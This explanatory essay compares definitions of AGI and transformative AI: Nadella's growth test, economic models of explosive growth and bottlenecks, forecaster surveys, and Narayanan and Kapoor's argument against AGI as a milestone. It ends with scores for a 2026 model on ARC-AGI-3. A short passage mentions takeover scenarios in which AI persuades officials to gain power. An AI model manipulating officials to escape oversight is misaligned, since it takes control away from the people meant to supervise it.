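Under Cotra's 2020 definition, an AI could be transformative even if nobody used it. Her newer milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, requires working robots, mines and factories, whatever the AI could do in principle. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also expects a period when AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, but nobody is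 sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable, and therefore whether the milestone has been reached.

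## Satya Nadella's ten percent test and the economics of growth

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, adopted an economic growth rate as his test of AGI while some AI risk researchers were turning away from such measures. His threshold of 10 percent a year is far below the 30 percent in Cotra's 2020 definition, but well above any rate the world economy has sustained.

### What Nadella proposed

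In the February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella what Microsoft would do with all its AI if its yearly AI revenue rose from $13 billion to $130 billion. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was economic growth. He said that AI companies declaring they had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and added, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

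The next month he spoke at the annual meeting of Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm. In the transcript, Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025), he says that AGI will have arrived when "the developed world is growing at 10%".

The two tests can give different results. If rich countries produce 60 percent of world output and grow at 10 percent a year while the rest of the world grows at 4 percent, world growth is 7.6 percent (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4). AGI has then arrived by the Madrona test but not by the podcast test. Nadella told Madrona that the whole world would get AI at the same time. If it spread that evenly, the two growth rates would be closer. The Madrona test is better at excluding growth unrelated to AI, because rich countries have less room to grow by copying technology from richer ones.

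It is also unclear whether the 10 percent includes inflation. On the podcast Nadella also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent for the developed world after inflation. He mistakenly put the developed world's current growth at about 2 percent, or zero after inflation. The usual growth figures, such as the 2.8 percent that GeekWire (2025) gives for the United States in 2024, already exclude inflation. The difference between 5 and 10 percent matters because an economy takes about twice as long to double at the lower rate. He also did not say how long the growth would have to last.

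Microsoft could lose rights if OpenAI's board declared AGI, so it had an interest in a demanding test. The board could not meet a test of 10 percent world economic growth just by declaring that AGI had been achieved.

But Nadella also had a better reason to avoid a work-based definition. Patel asked him whether AI would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella replied that cognitive labour keeps changing. If AI sorts his email, he can spend his time reviewing the few drafts that matter, and if AI learns to do that too, he will have something else to do. A work-based definition therefore needs a fixed list of tasks, which a growth test doesn't need because it measures what the economy produces, whoever does the work.

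Growth also depends on many things besides AI. Nadella thinks the law may be the biggest limit on AI, because a human has to be liable for what it does. A country with excellent AI could therefore fail his test for years.

### The argument from capital spending

At Madrona, Nadella supported his test with arithmetic. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres and other equipment needs, by his estimate, a return of roughly $100 billion a year. Customers will pay that much only if the AI is worth several times as much to them. He concluded that this can't happen without widespread economic growth.

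AI has to make customers richer for the investment to pay off, but this requires far less than 10 percent growth. Suppose customers gain $4 for every $1 they pay. The $100 billion in revenue then corresponds to $400 billion in value, or 0.4 percent of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Investing ten times as much would bring this to 4 percent. Either gain would also be one-off, because creating the same value again the following year adds nothing further to growth.

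Growth of 10 percent would at first add $10 trillion to world output each year. For AI to add that much, its revenue would have to rise by $2.5 trillion every year under the same assumption. Investors could earn very good returns from much smaller increases in revenue.

Patel asked why Microsoft was investing only $80 billion, and not $800 billion, if 10 percent growth was a real possibility. Nadella replied that supply can't run too far ahead of demand, so he watches how much customers pay to use AI models. This is sensible, but it means he bases his decisions on revenue and not on the measure he recommends for AGI.

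Patel also thought that 10 percent growth would probably require something like AGI in the ordinary sense. He put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year, so adding tens of trillions to output would mean automating or assisting human labour on an enormous scale. If he is right, AI that raised growth to 10 percent, and so met Nadella's test, would usually meet a work-based definition of AGI too. AI could still meet the work-based definition but fail Nadella's test if growth stayed low.

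### How fast the Industrial Revolution was

Nadella told Madrona that 10 percent "may have been the peak" of the Industrial Revolution. It wasn't. These are the growth rates for Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, that Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, calculated from revised historical data:

| Period | Growth in output, percent a year |
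|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 |
| 1950–1973 | 3.36 |

Growth in single years sometimes exceeded these averages, but no period came close to 10 percent. The fastest period was after the Second World War. Output per person grew even more slowly. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts its growth at 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870.

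Growth was slow because the new technology at first affected only a small part of the economy. Crafts estimates that steam power raised annual productivity growth by less than 0.02 percentage points between 1760 and 1830.

World output has never grown at 10 percent a year for long either. According to the OECD's *The World Economy*, it grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1998, its best half-century, compared with 1.6 percent between 1820 and 1950. Output grew sixfold in those 48 years, which would take 19 years at 10 percent growth.

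If Nadella literally meant "Industrial Revolution type of growth", as he put it on the podcast, the United States would have passed his test in 2024, when it grew 2.8 percent without much help from AI. A more charitable reading is that he wants a comparable acceleration. British growth rose about 3.5-fold between 1700–1760 and 1830–1856, and the same increase would bring American growth to almost 10 percent. However, Nadella did not make this argument, and the British acceleration took about a century.

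The Industrial Revolution changed the world because growth continued for so long, but anyone applying a 10 percent test in nineteenth-century Britain would have missed it. An economy that grows at 2.4 percent a year for a hundred years becomes almost eleven times as large, while one that grows at 10 percent a year for ten years becomes 2.6 times as large.

### How economists use the terms

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal (2025) define transformative AI as AI that causes a large and sustained rise in productivity growth. Like Nadella's definition, this one is based on effects, but a short boom would not meet it. Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can do all the tasks humans can do. Their definition is based on work and is stricter than OpenAI's, which requires only "most economically valuable work".

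Some economists define AGI less strictly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that do tasks better than the vast majority of current workers, especially office workers.

If economists define AGI and its effect on the economy separately, they can ask whether AGI would be transformative. Nadella's definition makes that question pointless because, under it, AGI hasn't arrived until growth reaches 10 percent.

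Productivity growth also differs from output growth. Between 1800 and 1830, British output grew by 1.62 percent a year, but total hours worked grew by 1.33 percent, so output per hour grew by only 0.29 percent. A rapidly growing population could help a country pass Nadella's test without making anyone more productive.

Economists often go further and separate out the contribution of capital, such as machines and buildings. The formula Crafts uses is

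output growth = *α* × capital growth + (1 − *α*) × labour growth + growth in total factor productivity.

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that the growth of capital and labour does not explain. If AI workers are software running on computers, adding more of them counts as adding capital. Suppose *α* is 0.4 and the stock of capital grows by 20 percent a year because companies are building data centres. This alone adds 8 percentage points to output growth and nothing to total factor productivity growth, but output per hour of human work would rise sharply. Whether such AI counts as transformative could therefore depend on which kind of productivity we mean.

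### Why AGI might cause rapid growth

One argument for expecting rapid growth is that companies could build more AI workers whenever it was profitable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that machines have always needed human labour, so a shortage of people eventually limits what more machines can add. A farm with one driver, for example, has little use for ten tractors. If AI could do all human work, companies could build workers as well as machines, and a shortage of people would no longer impose this limit.

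The growth rate would then depend mainly on how much people reinvest. Suppose every $100 of machines, including the AI that runs them, produces $50 of output a year. Each year, people invest 30 percent of that output in new machines, and 5 percent of the existing machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $15 − $5 = $10 a year for every $100, so output grows by 10 percent a year without any new inventions. This can continue as long as there is enough land, energy and raw material.

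AI workers could also do research. *The Reality of Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter, explains that for most of history a larger population produced more inventions. Better technology then let the population grow, so both accelerated. This stopped when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that AI could restart the process, because a richer society could build more AI researchers, whose ideas would make it richer still. Growth would then speed up from year to year. Epoch AI, a research institute, has built a model called GATE that connects investment in computing to the share of tasks AI can do and to economic output.

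Some estimates from this research are far above Nadella's threshold. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Korinek of an economy after AGI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year. They also report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, consider it about 50 percent likely by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. That is a high probability for something that has never happened, but it also means that two researchers who take explosive growth seriously think AGI could easily arrive without it. Regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want could all prevent such growth.

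Here too, each improvement is harder to find than the last, which is the obstacle Forethought considered for AI software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that overcoming it requires AI to become cheaper to run as well as more capable. Otherwise the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number can't keep progress growing exponentially.

### Bottlenecks

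The main argument against expecting rapid growth is that output depends on the tasks AI can't do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that growth could in principle accelerate without limit, but that the sectors that are hard to improve hold it back.

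Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and every unit of output takes one hour of desk work and one hour of manual work. Fifty people do each kind. AI then takes over all the desk work at almost no cost, and the 50 desk workers move to manual jobs. Twice as many people now do manual work, so output doubles.

If this doubling of output takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, because 2^(1/10) is 1.072. The extra growth then stops because everybody is doing manual work by that point, so it would not help if the AI became a million times faster at desk work.

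If AI doubles output over ten years relative to what it would otherwise have been, and the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without it, total growth is 9.3 percent a year. By Nadella's test, AGI has not arrived. If the same doubling took nine years, growth would be 10.2 percent and AGI would have arrived. If it took twenty, growth would be only 5.6 percent. The AI could be identical in all three cases. By the economists' definition, it might not be transformative in any of them, depending on how long growth must last to count as "sustained".

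The example assumes that more desk work can't make up for a shortage of manual work, which is usually too pessimistic. For instance, a company might plan better and need fewer deliveries. But the example also optimistically assumes that every accountant can become a plumber or a nurse. If only half of the 50 desk workers found manual jobs, output would rise by 50 percent, or about 4 percent a year over the decade.

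The result also depends heavily on how much work AI can do. With fixed proportions, automating a share *a* of labour multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*), provided everyone finds work in the remaining tasks.

| Share of labour automated | Output multiplies by | Added growth a year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 | 2.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 | 7.2 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 | 26 percent |
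| 99 percent | 100 | 58 percent |

So bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth for a decade or more, and growth can continue even while they persist. If AI halved the share of work left to people every year, output would double every year, even though human work would remain essential throughout. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can similarly run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

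But if some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows. In the example, output can't rise more than a hundredfold if 1 percent of labour can never be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a related conclusion from a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, that explosive growth requires removing every "weak link" in production.

Economists may disagree about whether AGI would cause explosive growth partly because they define AGI differently. The AI in the example might meet a cognitive definition, since it does all the desk work, but it produces only one doubling. AGI in Korinek and Suh's sense can also do manual work, so by definition no task remains a bottleneck because AI can't do it.

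Bottlenecks also affect what GDP measures. As automated desk work became almost free, it would soon count for very little in GDP, so the statistics would increasingly reflect the slower-growing part of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore focuses on the growth of physical things, such as buildings and manufactured goods, and warns that they could multiply without GDP showing it clearly. Nadella's test could then miss a huge industrial expansion.

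### Estimates from the tasks AI can do now

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The figure falls below 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because they depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success.

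His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI handled tasks worth 5 percent of output and made them 13 percent cheaper, the gain would be 0.65 percent. The gain is large only if both inputs are large.

Other economists have reached much higher figures by similar reasoning. Karger and colleagues put Acemoglu's estimate at around 0.07 percentage points a year, and report that Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3. The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how many tasks companies can profitably automate. Adding 1.3 points to growth of 2 percent would give 3.3 percent, only a third of what Nadella asks for.

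None of these estimates shows what AGI would do. Acemoglu considered the adoption he thought realistic in the near term, and Aghion and Bunel started from a list of tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software. If AI could do every task, the share in the calculation would be 100 percent. Karger and colleagues make much the same point when they describe Acemoglu's pessimism as partly compatible with the optimism of Korinek and Philip Trammell, who reviewed models of explosive growth. The two sides agree on much of the economics but apply it to very different AI.

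### Growth after the last bottleneck

In his 2025 account of work after AGI, when AI can do everything, Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from other work. As *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates his definition, a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, but stand-up comedy probably isn't, because the economy could keep growing with the comedians it has.

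In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, although people may still do some other work. Growth then comes from adding computing power. This removes the limit in the desk-worker example, but it doesn't guarantee any particular growth rate. If the computing power available for work grows by 3 percent a year, output will eventually grow at about that rate, and AI would fail Nadella's test however capable it was.

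*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives reasons to doubt that the last bottlenecks will disappear. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground or folding clothes. If some essential physical task were impossible to automate, people would have to keep doing it however much computing power there was. If computing power is limited, people would also have to keep doing essential tasks that could be automated but would take too much of it.

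Fast growth wouldn't necessarily benefit workers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases its projections on Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, in which full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Nadella told Patel that a stable democracy can't have a return on capital and none on labour, and that this too would limit the use of AI. His test doesn't reflect this concern, because output can grow by 10 percent while wages fall.

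### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters how much growth they expected from very capable AI. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and several hundred members of the public.

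They described three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do the work of any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent, write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it, and help in almost any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Such AI would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI and might well meet it. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

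The table shows median forecasts of American growth for 2045–2049, in percent a year. Each respondent also gave a low forecast, which they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high forecast, which they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The last column shows the range from the median low forecast to the median high forecast.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
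|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 |
| General public | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 |
| AI experts | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 |

The typical respondent in every group thinks that even if AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030, it probably still won't pass Nadella's test two decades later. The economists expect it to add only one percentage point to growth. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, shortages of infrastructure and the fact that earlier technologies never caused the growth that the test requires.

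Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent in the rapid scenario. Outside the survey, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30 percent or more a year by the end of the decade.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours, so the medians may not represent the views of the wider group. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this can't correct for differences in opinion between those who completed the survey and those who didn't.

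The survey also asked about growth in only two periods, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The first is mostly over before the rapid scenario is complete, and the second could come after a boom has ended. In the example of the desk workers, if AI took over their work during the 2030s, growth would be 9.3 percent for that decade and back to 2 percent by 2045. An economist who expected this would have given a low forecast for both periods.

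Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of the disagreement about 2050. Respondents' differing views of how fast AI would improve explained less of it than their differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

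## Arguments for dropping AGI as a milestone

If forecasters disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, the date AGI arrives matters less than people tend to assume. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it hardly matters. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they argued that businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans if a company announces AGI, whatever the definition.

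The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute had published a month earlier. *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control. It also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies with large effects. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolutions did.

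### The argument step by step

Their case against AGI as a milestone has five steps:

1. A milestone should be easy to recognise, and reaching it should change what people ought to do.
2. AI affects the economy only through diffusion, as firms and institutions adopt it and reorganise around it.
3. Diffusion takes decades, even if the technology improves quickly.
4. So no level of capability marks a sudden change in the economy.
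5. A threshold based on effects does mark a real change, but nobody can tell that a system has met it until the effects have occurred.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by contrasting AGI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its use soon affected the war. They expect that AGI's arrival will not be obvious and will not quickly have such effects.

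For the second and third steps, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. The table gives his examples for AI beside the equivalent stages for electric power in factories.

| Stage | Electric power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The electric motor | Language models |
| Products | Motors suited to factory machinery | AI code editors |
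| Early adoption | Owners replace a steam engine with a motor | Individuals make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Owners redesign the factory | Software tailored closely to each user |

The fifth step also applies to the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that whether AI can outperform people at most economically valuable work depends on the world as well as the AI. For example, a medical researcher runs experiments on people. If we never let an AI do that on its own, it can't do the researcher's job, however capable it is. They therefore call it a "category error" to test for this kind of AGI in a laboratory.

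Even after growth starts to rise, it may be too early to judge the effects. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions that raise productivity growth only while they are spreading, such as the light bulb, from inventions with longer-lived effects, such as the dynamo and the microscope. Both kinds could look the same in the statistics in their early years.

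In their view, the other kinds of definition don't help, because nobody can observe whether a system understands the world as a person does, and developers can train a system to pass a test without making it useful. They imagine a much better version of o3, the OpenAI model released shortly before they wrote. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download and run a chess program. It might meet several definitions of AGI but still fail at many jobs, partly because it could not learn from experience without retraining.

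### Weak points in the argument

Slow effects can still be a reason to act now. Suppose AI that can fully replace translators will take 20 years to spread through the economy. An 18-year-old who plans to work as a translator until she is 65 should want to know that it exists. So the fourth step doesn't by itself show that reaching AGI would be irrelevant to people's plans.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about differences between occupations is stronger than their argument about slow diffusion. They expect useful products to arrive at very different times in different occupations, because general abilities need a lot of field-specific work before anyone can rely on them. One date for all occupations would therefore be misleading even if diffusion were fast. For example, an announcement of AGI wouldn't tell a student interested in translation much about that field.

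The claim that we can recognise effects only afterwards also seems too strong, because trials can reveal some of them before the whole economy adopts the technology. A hospital can try an AI on one ward for a year, and Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test similarly relies on a trial in a real job. Such trials reveal much more than a laboratory test, but they don't show what happens after competitors, courts and customers respond.

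When the essay appeared, a declaration of AGI would have had one definite consequence, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied rights and payments to it. But this is a poor counterexample, because the companies could have tied the same terms to any event, and they later chose dates instead.

### The electrification of American factories

The main historical evidence for slow diffusion comes from electric power. A wiki summary of the debate, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, dates the invention of electric motors to the 1880s and the resulting gains in factory productivity to the 1920s. This fits the delay of two to four decades that Sarma and colleagues report, citing the economic historian Paul David's 1990 work among others.

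In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building. Belts connected the machines to the shafts, so owners had to place each machine where a shaft could drive it. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, belts and layout. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, points out that this brought little advantage.

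The large gains required a separate motor for each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a different building, new machinery and workers with different skills. Other technologies have required comparable changes. The IMF (2025) notes that steam power moved workers into factories and that computers required firms to reshape their administration.

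In the 1880s, knowing that the electric motor had arrived would not have been enough for a factory owner to decide when to rebuild. That decision depended on the age of the building, the price of power and whether anyone nearby knew how to design an electric factory.

The long life of factory buildings may also explain much of the delay, which limits how far the example applies to AI. Suppose owners redesign a factory only when they have to rebuild it anyway, and a building lasts 40 years. If the buildings vary evenly in age, half the factories still have the old layout after 20 years. If offices can change their whole way of working every five years, the same calculation has half of them reorganised after two and a half years. Electrification therefore shows that reorganisation can take decades, but not that it must take that long with software.

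### Does AI spread faster than electricity?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". Millions of people can get access to a product in a day, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They were replying to people who expect rapid diffusion, who often point out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months.

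They pointed out that the popular chart of ChatGPT's growth compares it with social networks, which aren't much use until your friends join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. The chart also stops after two months. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

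The last figure helps their case less than it seems to. They acknowledge that use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports their view that products matter as well as capabilities, but it also shows that one software update can remove a barrier to adoption, far faster than factories could be rebuilt in 1900.

Wide use doesn't guarantee higher productivity. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. They also report that a study of the Danish labour market found hardly any effect from AI up to early 2024. Both findings concern older systems. Weak early results are also what we would expect from any technology that requires reorganisation, including one that later transforms the economy, so we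 can't infer from them whether AI will take five years or forty to do so.

### Could AI deploy itself?

A sufficiently capable AI might redesign an office itself. It could study how a firm works, learn the job as a new employee does and fix its own mistakes. The firm would then have to reorganise much less. On this view the history of earlier technologies, such as motors in factories, is a poor guide, because none of them could help with its own adoption.

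Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the barriers are outside the AI, so better AI doesn't remove them. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

The strength of this reply depends on how much each stage of adoption contributes to the delay. Suppose a hospital needs one year to develop a product, then three years to train staff and change their routines, then six years to get approval and settle who is liable. If AI makes the first two stages ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4 (0.1 + 0.3 + 6). If it also halves the third stage, by preparing better evidence for regulators, the total falls to 3.4 years. So AI could speed up its own adoption a great deal without making it sudden. In a business that needs no approval, only the first two stages apply, so the delay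 falls from four years to less than five months.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that observing current systems can settle this question, because the claim is about much more capable systems.

### Harm without diffusion

A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained that their argument about jobs relies on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can strengthen its defences.

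They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. By their account, he agreed with them about the labour market but not about safety, because he thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee.

Slow diffusion may even make misuse worse, because defenders are often hospitals, banks and water companies, which have to buy products and train staff before they can use AI for security. If that takes them three years and criminals need only three weeks to adopt AI, the criminals have an advantage for most of those three years, even if the technology favours defenders in the end. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in defences for much the same reason, but they concede that governments have been reluctant.

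In security, a new capability can meet the first step's requirement by changing what people should do at once, but that capability need not be AGI. An AI that finds flaws in software better than any human could be dangerous without being able to write a decent novel or run a shop. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. This objection refutes the claim that capability thresholds don't matter, but gives little support for using AGI as a threshold.

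Narayanan and Kapoor separately address the fear that AI will take control. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI, from power, which people give it through access to money, machines and the internet. Society could therefore have very capable AI and still limit its power. They expect businesses to want oversight because unsupervised AI is risky for businesses too. This expectation fails in Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which AI persuades officials or a careless government puts it to use.

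### What the two authors have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities kept improving rapidly. They therefore found it strange that interest in their work rose in 2025 when GPT-5 disappointed people. In their opinion, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect support for their view.

That makes the view hard to test by watching AI improve. Kapoor and Narayanan even describe their basic claim, that a long chain of causes separates a capability from its effect on society, as almost tautological. But economic data could refute their claim that the chain takes decades. In May 2026 the data still fit that claim. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Thompson's observations that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

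They have also updated their account of what AI can do. That same month, Google claimed that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They and three colleagues replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied an existing system. But they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no human help.

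Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again. In 2025 they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. He added that he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. The following month the pair published an essay that their *At a glance* lists as "AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research". The "yet" matters because, by their own account, progress by agents on such research would count against their thesis far more than an announcement of AGI would.

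*AI is not normal technology* objects to inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is like earlier technologies. Its author accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but thinks nothing follows about what comes later. This is logically right, because AI might begin to improve itself after spreading slowly, which electricity never did. But most of the case against AGI as a milestone still stands, because self-improving AI might arrive well before or well after a system that meets a given definition of AGI.

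### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given up the word "AGI" for a different reason. He prefers "powerful AI" because he wants his predictions to be more precise. His definition, as AI Snake Oil quotes it, includes abilities such as proving unsolved mathematical theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. It also includes things the AI is in a position to do, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions.

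In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. According to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

It is easier to check whether an AI has each ability on a list than whether it is "general". Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, but literary critics agree much less often on whether a novel is extremely good. The parts of the definition quoted here also don't specify whether an AI that proves theorems but writes dull novels counts as powerful.

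Amodei's definition is more precise than the Charter's about what the AI can do, but its second half still mixes capability with deployment. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model. One has an internet connection, a budget and control of a laboratory, while the other can only answer questions in a chat window. They have the same abilities, but only the first can order materials or direct experiments. If a government banned the first arrangement, powerful AI might cease to exist without any change to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor use Amodei's definition as an example of how people confuse capability with power.

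### Altman's doubts about the word

Sam Altman has called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to *Why there is no AGI*, a Substack essay about the industry's retreat from it. This view is awkward for him because OpenAI's mission depends on the term, as does its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI. If the term isn't useful, it is unclear how OpenAI would decide that the promise applied.

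The remark doesn't offer a replacement milestone. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft now avoids the ambiguity of "AGI" by using dates and a payment cap. The Charter can't do the same, because a promise to help another project in, say, 2032 would be pointless if nobody was close to building anything dangerous by then.

### AGI as a research goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's guiding goal, or "North Star". They object that the term hides choices about values and who makes them. This would be a problem even if AGI were easy to recognise and transformed the economy overnight.

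The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter depends on judgements about which work matters, although "progress towards AGI" sounds like a technical description. The choice between counting jobs and counting wages decides how much a care worker's job matters compared with a lawyer's, and unpaid care doesn't count either way. Most of the people whose work the definition counts or leaves out had no say in it.

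The natural alternative to using AGI as a milestone is to pursue specific goals and say who chose them. "Halve the time it takes to diagnose a rare disease" is much clearer than "build AGI". People would still disagree about whether that goal deserves more money than cheaper software, but they would be arguing openly about values instead of about what "AGI" means.

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents cross the capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They therefore still use thresholds, but separate ones for different fields instead of a single one for everything. It should be easier to agree on what an AI must do to transform insurance than on what it must do to be generally intelligent. But someone still has to decide how large a change in insurance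 counts as transformative, and the term "transformative AI" has the same problem for the whole economy. They also regard these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient, so an agent could cross the one for insurance years before insurers changed how they work.

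## GPT-6 Astra judged by each kind of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that an announcement of AGI should change nobody's plans. OpenAI came close to making one on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", as Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports.

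Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had used Nvidia chips to train Astra. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Neither man gave a definition of AGI with his claim, so we have to supply one to check it.

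### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played them before the test launched. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. The test therefore measures both whether a system succeeds and how much experience it needs, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

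ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. These are the scores, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
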